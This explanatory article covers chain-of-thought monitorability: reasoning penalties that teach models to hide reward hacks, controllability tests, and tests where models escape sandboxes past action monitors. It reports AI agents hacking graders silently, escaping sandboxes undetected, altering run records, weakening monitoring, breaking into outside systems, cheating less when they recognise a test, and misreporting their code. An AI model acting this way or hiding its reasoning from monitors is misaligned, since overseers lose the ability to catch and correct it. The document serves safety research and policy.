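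OpenAI also tracked monitorability over two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. OpenAI attributes readable reasoning to the model learning from such training that nobody will punish it for its thoughts. But it also warned that reasoning could become less readable even if no grader sees it, because of length limits, spillover or random drift in the model's writing. The two runs cannot rule out these effects at a larger scale.

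To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and the smaller model is easier to monitor. Choosing it requires extra compute and slightly lowers capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

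OpenAI recovered some information missing from the original reasoning by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything sketchy. This improved monitors' performance, especially when the original reasoning was short. The new chain of thought helped them more than the model's answer did. A developer who penalized admissions in that new reasoning could lose this evidence too.

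### Control over the chain of thought

A model that knows about a monitor could try to hide its reasoning without further training. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, tests a simpler version of that ability by giving models instructions about how to write their reasoning. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with one such instruction, such as to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or end every sentence with a given word. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that comply.

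The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their reasoning often included statements that they were breaking the instruction, but they kept breaking it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised the score slightly. OpenAI also used automated search to find prompts that made models comply more often, but the improvement carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

Larger models scored somewhat higher, although the difference shrank at the largest sizes. Longer reasoning lowered the scores. Reinforcement learning also lowered the score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math more than tenfold, but this was the only model for which OpenAI reported the trend during training.

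These low scores are weak evidence about the effect of a reasoning penalty. A model that cannot avoid the word "test" when asked may still learn to avoid it if hundreds of updates reward it for that, much as Anwar and colleagues' Qwen models learned to hide their hacks. OpenAI likewise warns that direct optimization pressure could reduce monitorability even while controllability stays low.

At least one released model scored higher than any model in the March test. In October 2026, Cheng pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its chain of thought better than any then-current model. Nobody noticed this when it was released because the test did not exist yet. Another forum user described the model as an outlier in several respects, so its score is weak evidence of a trend.

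Stronger evidence came in December from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, describes a test in which models were explicitly instructed to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

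### Why reasoning can become less readable without a penalty

In November 2026, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models affect controllability and the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, two proxies for monitorability.

For pretraining, they looked at perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Over $T$ tokens it is

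$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower one. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could later solve harder problems without written reasoning. One plausible reason is that published text often skips steps, so predicting the next word well can require working out the missing steps internally.

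draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so a developer cannot simply avoid this pressure as it could avoid grading thoughts. Pachocki and colleagues also found that some changes of architecture improve reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and model-written data can raise controllability. They call both proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

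The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March result, in which reinforcement learning made OLMo far less controllable, but both could hold if the effect depends on what the training rewards. OLMo was trained on maths, which rewarded correct answers but not obeying an instruction about lowercase letters. Training on a broader mix of tasks, many of which reward following instructions, might make a model more controllable. This explanation is untested, but researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model on the two kinds of task.

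The December 2025 finding that monitorability stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning does not show whether models became better at hiding their reasoning on request, because it concerns a different measure. A model can improve at hiding its reasoning and still write openly when nobody asks it to hide anything.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of reasoning becoming less readable despite a policy against penalizing it. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes the decline since GPT-5.6 Sol to greater capability, and says that neither direct pressure on the chain of thought nor architectural changes, including recurrent depth, caused it. The post objects that OpenAI did not consider changes in the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of developers monitoring chains of thought. Both explanations imply that keeping graders away from the reasoning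 was not enough to keep it readable. Outsiders cannot easily check either explanation, because they cannot retrain Astra with different data.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. This would make monitorability harder to measure, because testing whether monitors catch misconduct requires enough cases of it.

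### Reasoning without text

凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's December results, Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve problems that take about 6 minutes. These estimates are somewhat higher than those OpenAI published with the model, but both sets show a large jump.

The same reasoning penalty could favour honest work in one model and silent hacking in a later one. In the earlier numerical example, with a penalty of 0.5, a silent hack had to succeed more than 62.5% of the time to beat honest work. If a hack is complicated and a model succeeds at it silently only half the time, hacking earns an average reward of 0.475, compared with 0.60 for honest work. A later model might succeed silently 90% of the time and earn 0.875, which would make hacking the better option if honest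 work still earned 0.60.

The penalty also applies to fewer of the thoughts it was meant to discourage. If an agent considers hard-coding the five dates and rejects the idea without writing any of this down, the text contains nothing that a grader could penalize or a monitor could detect. An action penalty applies whether or not the model wrote out its thinking, but without that text, people investigating a suspicious action would have less evidence of its purpose.

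Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would probably require more planning than a model could do without writing it out. That argument still applies to long plans, but Astra's results suggest that it covers a shrinking range of tasks.

Developers can monitor a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of internal monitoring. The first uses activation probes, detectors that read the numbers a model computes as it processes text, so they do not depend on what it writes. Penalizing a model based on their output during training could recreate the old problem, because training would then favour internal patterns that the probes miss.

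### Monitors that see only actions

If reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on actions. But one of AISI's December tests suggests that the actions of recent models are also harder to monitor.

Researchers told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach and do. A monitor checked the agent's actions but did not read its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name Derwent.

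Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. About 16% of all runs, including refusals, ended in an undetected escape. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure estimates how often customers would see such an escape. The 45% also depends on both how well the model escapes and how often the monitor fails, so it isn't the monitor's miss rate. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

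The test is still a warning for developers who rely on an action penalty, because graders could detect a smaller share of hacks as agents improve, unless the graders improve too.

Reading the reasoning can still compensate for some of this. OpenAI found that Astra agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning was transparent when they did so. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. However, it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

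### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it believes someone is testing it. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor, so a monitored test could be a poor guide to unmonitored work.

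A model thinking about being tested does not prove that the thought affected its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to look for such an effect using evidence from inside the model. A language model judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made behaviour better or worse.

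peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such an effect directly. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same underlying model, received a task that contained a deliberate opportunity to cheat. In half of the comparison, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

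| Model | Cheating without the added line | Cheating with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer who counted only executed cheats in the labelled version would have seen about a fifth as much cheating as occurred in the other version. Similarly, an action penalty applied only in recognizable tests can reduce cheating there without reducing it as much elsewhere.

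Fable 5.2's own account of its work made some runs look honest to peralice at first, because the model claimed to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code. Checking the code against the claim revealed the cheating.

peralice calls the results very tentative. They concern one added line, which peralice chose because it had seemed especially revealing in earlier work, and one task on which the model was already known to cheat. Across a wider benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Some of that improvement may be real, but some may come from recognizing the kinds of traps the benchmark uses.

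### Separating the effect of a reasoning penalty

Tests of released models rarely isolate the effect of a reasoning penalty, because the models differ in many other ways. Google acknowledges that Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models. In a separate small training run by Google, pressure on the reasoning increased silent hacks. Such pressure may therefore explain Argon's decline in monitorability, but so may its capabilities and other parts of its training.

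The scaling experiments come closer to a controlled comparison, but neither compares a model whose reasoning affected its reward with an otherwise identical model whose reasoning did not. One tracks how controllability changed across OLMo checkpoints during a single reinforcement learning run. The other measures how monitorability varies with size across OpenAI's family of models.

Outsiders often lack the information they need to measure readability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* identifies two indicators of the reasoning's quality, naturalness and faithfulness, and two of its usefulness for monitoring: how well a monitor detects misconduct and how much the reasoning adds to the monitor's performance. Outsiders also need access to the chain of thought itself. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four indicators.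 If the scores fell between two releases, an outsider with all four would still need the training records, including what the graders could read, to investigate whether a reasoning penalty was responsible.

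## What developers and researchers recommend

Developers and researchers disagree about how strictly to avoid training pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI has a rule against grading reasoning, while the 2025 position paper allows for exceptions. Some researchers want to train reasoning deliberately, and Redwood Research thinks a ban on grading it may not address larger problems.

### OpenAI's rule

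In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that a model has no direct incentive to hide misaligned ideas in its chain of thought if training rewards only the outcome of the reasoning and never supervises the reasoning itself. OpenAI has tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker described it as an ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of OpenAI's frontier models. The commitment covers penalties on reasoning but not spillover. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken the rule.

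OpenAI compares the chain of thought to private human thought. Reinforcement learning teaches the model that it can think anything there without penalty, just as people aren't punished for "thought crimes". The comparison describes the training incentive better than it describes the model's privacy. For Astra, OpenAI monitors complete records of the model's internal work, including its chains of thought, and the system alerts people who can stop the work. A forbidden plan can therefore end a run, even though it never lowers a reward in training. If a model is told this, it has an incentive to write less, and OpenAI's agents did write less when told about a monitor.

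The rule also protects only part of a model's thinking. Pachocki does not expect a model to write down misaligned tendencies that don't depend on written reasoning. Developers can monitor only the extra capability that the model gains by reasoning in text.

A model's chain of thought is becoming harder to separate from its other text. Pachocki says that models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. If the working-days agent messages a second agent on the same task and proposes hard-coding the five dates, a developer can penalize the message without breaking the rule, because it is an output. But the model may already have written almost the same sentence in its chain of thought, and the penalty could teach it to leave the idea out of both.

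### What the rule leaves unpunished

Under OpenAI's rule, an agent that plans to special-case the tests but then writes honest code can receive the full reward, so training may reinforce the plan along with the code. The GPT-4o-mini experiment showed that training on honest answers that follow thoughts of hacking can make a model hack more in some conditions. One reason to accept this risk, given by Korbak and colleagues, is that a readable chain of thought can reveal a model's goals and motives before it does anything wrong. Penalizing the thoughts could remove that warning without changing the goals.

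A developer who does not grade reasoning has to correct misconduct by grading actions. Pachocki describes the usual method, in which an AI grader rewards the model according to whether its actions fit a written specification. This works very well on average but can be brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned.

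Developers can also respond to a revealing thought by repairing the task that prompted it. Korbak and colleagues warn that even this might put a kind of evolutionary pressure on reasoning over several training runs. Suppose 100 tasks have flawed graders, and the model hacks openly on 80 of them and silently on 20. Using a monitor, the developer finds and repairs 72 of the openly hacked tasks. If the next model behaves the same way, it will hack silently on 20 of the 28 tasks that are still flawed, so the share of silent hacks will rise from 20% to 71%. This pressure is weaker than that of a reasoning penalty because a repaired task no longer rewards the hack, whether or not the model mentions it.

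### Whether users should see the reasoning

OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it. A secondary purpose was to prevent distillation, in which another developer trains a model on the text.

The drawback of this policy is that users cannot check how the model reached an answer. Korbak and colleagues note that visible reasoning would let users observe and report problems, but they think it could also create pressure to make the reasoning "look safe" and avoid legal or reputational trouble. They do not recommend for or against showing it.

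That pressure might arise when a customer reads "I could just return the expected numbers" and complains, even though the agent rejects the idea in its next sentence and writes honest code. The company's quickest remedy would be to train the agent not to write such sentences, which would penalize it for considering an option it rejected.

Some evidence suggests that developers of models with visible reasoning supervise that reasoning. OpenAI lists a DeepSeek-R1 model among those that give access to their full chain of thought, and DeepSeek used a safety reward model that evaluated reasoning as well as answers. But this is only one company, and it may not have done this because the reasoning was visible.

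Hiding the reasoning from customers is not enough if the people who rate answers for training can still see it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reasoning might influence those ratings, and a reward model trained on them could pass on the raters' preferences without receiving a chain of thought as input.

A developer could compromise by giving users a summary of the agent's reasoning written by a separate model. Training that model to write presentable summaries would not push the agent to change its own reasoning. But users would have to trust the summary, so independent auditors would still need access to the full reasoning.

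### Weighing each case

Korbak and colleagues do not ask developers to stop grading reasoning. They make three recommendations to developers of frontier models:

1. "Develop effective evaluations of CoT monitorability." Developers and other researchers should work towards standard tests that show when chains of thought are sufficiently monitorable.
2. "Publish evaluation results in system cards when such evaluations exist." Developers should run credible tests periodically and report the results, methods and limitations, unless the tests demonstrably lack safety value for their use.
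3. "Use monitorability scores in training and deployment decisions." Developers should consider the scores alongside other tests of capability and safety, the performance of their monitors, and how likely the model is to misbehave.

Three examples illustrate the last recommendation. Developers might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning cannot be monitored, and explain the decision in the system card if they release the model. They might return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines during training. They might accept a small loss of monitorability if process supervision dramatically improves alignment.

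The last example conflicts with OpenAI's rule, although Pachocki was one of the paper's authors, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The authors signed as individuals, not for their employers. Korbak and colleagues justify the exception by arguing that an unconditional commitment to today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods. They find it "plausible, though far from clear" that some kinds of process supervision could substantially improve alignment. Process supervision might also help with tasks whose results are hard to judge.

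It is hard to measure whether a particular trade is worth making. Suppose an agent hacks in 20% of runs and a monitor catches 90% of the hacks, so 2% of all runs contain an undetected hack. Process supervision then reduces hacking to 5% of runs. If the monitor now catches 70% of hacks, the share of runs with an undetected hack falls to 1.5%. If it catches 50%, the share rises to 2.5%. The catch rate must therefore stay above 60% for the trade to be worthwhile, assuming the developer blocks every hack the monitor catches.

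Counting the monitor's flags would give the wrong answer here. With the catch rate at 50%, the share of runs correctly flagged drops from 18% to 2.5%. It falls more steeply than hacking itself, while undetected hacks become more common. A developer who wants to use this exception has to measure hacking without relying on the reasoning, for example with hidden tests or a close review of the code.

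There is also no agreed minimum for monitorability. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much a given setting needs, and that a monitor's accuracy is not enough to decide this. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the developer can easily ask the model to try again. A monitor that does well on ordinary runs may fail against an agent that is trying to evade it, so they suggest having a red team attack the safeguards.

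Measuring and publishing monitorability has wider support than any rule about training. The speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a recorded talk, thought most policies in this area involve complex trade-offs, but saw no significant downside to developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends standard tests of the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of reasoning. Tests of clarity and coherence would not be enough on their own, because the obfuscated reasoning in Anwar and colleagues' maths experiment was easy to read.

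draganover wants all the leading developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of tasks the models can do without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether a decline in monitorability is larger than better pretraining would explain.

### Giving the reasoning a character

One argument for deliberately shaping an agent's reasoning is that a penalty on actions can't distinguish between different reasons for the same action. Suppose the working-days agent writes identical honest code in two runs. In one, it reasons that hard-coded dates would mislead the person who asked for the function. In the other, it reasons that an assistant is supposed to avoid hard-coding and that a grader would notice. Both runs earn the same reward, so training reinforces both lines of thought. A developer who wants to favour the first has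 to take the reasoning into account during training.

Claude's chain of thought tends to read as if the assistant had written it, whereas OpenAI's models often reason like a detached planner noting what the assistant ought to say. If training strengthens the motives behind rewarded actions, it might directly strengthen good motives in a model that reasons in the assistant's own voice, but in a model that reasons like a planner it might instead strengthen the ability to predict what good behaviour looks like. On this argument, a model whose reasoning and output express the same character would be more robustly aligned, and a developer might have to optimize the chain of thought to get one.

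The evidence for this is weak. OpenAI's models have a fairly stable character despite their detached reasoning. Claude's character may be more stable, but that could be because Anthropic is better at training it. Developers could also train a character without a chain of thought and hope that it carries over into the reasoning. If it carried over completely, though, the reasoning would change about as much as under direct training, with many of the same risks.

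A more basic problem is that a grader can check only the text, so it would reward the sentence about misleading the user whether or not that concern influenced the code. Pachocki describes a related failure in models that start out with generally "aligned" thoughts. With enough training on very hard objectives, such a model can learn to adapt those thoughts to fit the goal. For example, the working-days agent might write that returning the expected numbers is helpful because the user urgently needs passing tests. Pachocki thinks this kind of reasoning probably contributed to recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

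Researchers could test the character argument by training two copies of a model, shaping only one copy's reasoning to be in the assistant's voice, and comparing their grader gaps. If the shaping changed the model's motives, the shaped copy should have a smaller gap, because its conduct would depend less on what it believes graders want. If the gaps are the same, the shaping probably changed little beyond how the reasoning is written.

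### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues propose another way to shape reasoning, by adding a training stage that uses their mutual-information reward. When they tried this on models whose reasoning had not been degraded, both monitors and activation probes predicted unsafe responses better, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

This proposal deals better with the objection that text can look good when the computation behind it isn't. A sentence about honesty is rewarded only if it makes the model's output easier to predict, so an agent that praises honest code and then hard-codes the dates should score poorly. But the reward doesn't favour good motives, because two runs that produce the same honest code can score equally high even if the model wrote it for very different reasons. The model could also still develop a private language.

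Taken literally, OpenAI's commitment would rule out this reward, because the reward puts direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought. Yet OpenAI is looking into training that encourages monitorability without encouraging obfuscation. If such training works, a narrower rule may be more useful than the current one. Under that rule, developers could reward reasoning for showing what the model is about to do, but would avoid rewarding it for looking acceptable.

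### Influences that a ban does not reach

Redwood Research warns both activists and company staff about spillover and about training on earlier models' text. Without this warning, they might campaign only for a ban on grading reasoning. OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of older ones, and its staff might find it very hard to trace an inherited habit of leaving thoughts out.

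Imitating an older model's written reasoning may cause a problem even if that model has no bad habit. A commenter on Redwood Research's review suggested that the imitation could teach a model that its chain of thought should look nice, when it would otherwise have learned to write about misaligned ideas. The commenter was unsure how much this matters in practice, and guessed that it matters little if the imitation comes before reinforcement learning. The concern fits a finding by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers that model-generated data can increase controllability.

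None of this justifies grading reasoning, since a ban has relatively minor drawbacks and Google's small training run suggests that direct pressure on reasoning can do real harm. The other influences are harder to remove because they come from things developers want to keep, such as rewards for good outputs, reuse of existing text and better pretraining. Redwood's argument is better read as a case for additional safeguards.

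Redwood Research also wants companies to take accidental grading of a model's reasoning seriously as a sign of how well they control their training. A company that can't reliably keep reasoning away from a grader may also fail at more important precautions. Redwood expects developers to hand more of the training work to AI systems, which could overlook such mistakes or even try to undermine safety efforts.

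OpenAI partly agrees that the rule is not enough. Pachocki writes that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and hopes to combine this monitoring with monitors that can read a model's internal activity. In the Astra system card, OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core research goal but says it also needs ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought. It has promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability past a certain limit without new evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but has not given a figure for that limit.

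### What Anthropic and Google do

Anthropic has shown its position mainly through its response to its own mistakes. It described the exposure of Mythos Preview's reasoning to graders as a technical error, which implies that it meant to keep the reasoning from them. It also said that it does not train against the monitor it uses to review training. These statements are weaker than a public commitment about future models. Redwood Research counts the exposure as at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic, so the company's intention was not enough to prevent it.

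For Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term evasion of oversight. An outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated low severity. Finding no sandbagging is reassuring only if the monitors would have recognized it, which depends partly on how much the model writes down.

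In its analysis of a small training run, Google studied the effects of grading the model's reasoning. Its general safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is organized around capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. Google commits to detecting when a model reaches those levels and to preparing mitigations. Under such a policy, losing the ability to monitor a model's reasoning would matter most where a mitigation depends on reading it.

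*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* welcomed the discussion of monitorability in system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That discussion still falls short of the reporting outsiders need. None of the three disclosed all four indicators in the audit described earlier.

### Rules in the European Union

The European Union addresses the subject in a code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

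ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as a possible mitigation under the code, alongside cleaning training data and releasing a model in stages. The position paper asks developers to report monitorability, and according to Constantin, the code makes that report a filing to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models.

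Developers could pursue transparency in very different ways. One might leave the model's reasoning alone, while another might penalize forbidden thoughts until the transcripts looked clean. The second company could show a regulator tidier examples even if its model hid more of its hacks. A filing would be more useful if it reported the share of known hacks that the reasoning failed to mention and described what the graders could read during training.

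Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. Pachocki wants companies' voluntary safety commitments to become widely mandated conditions for further development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.
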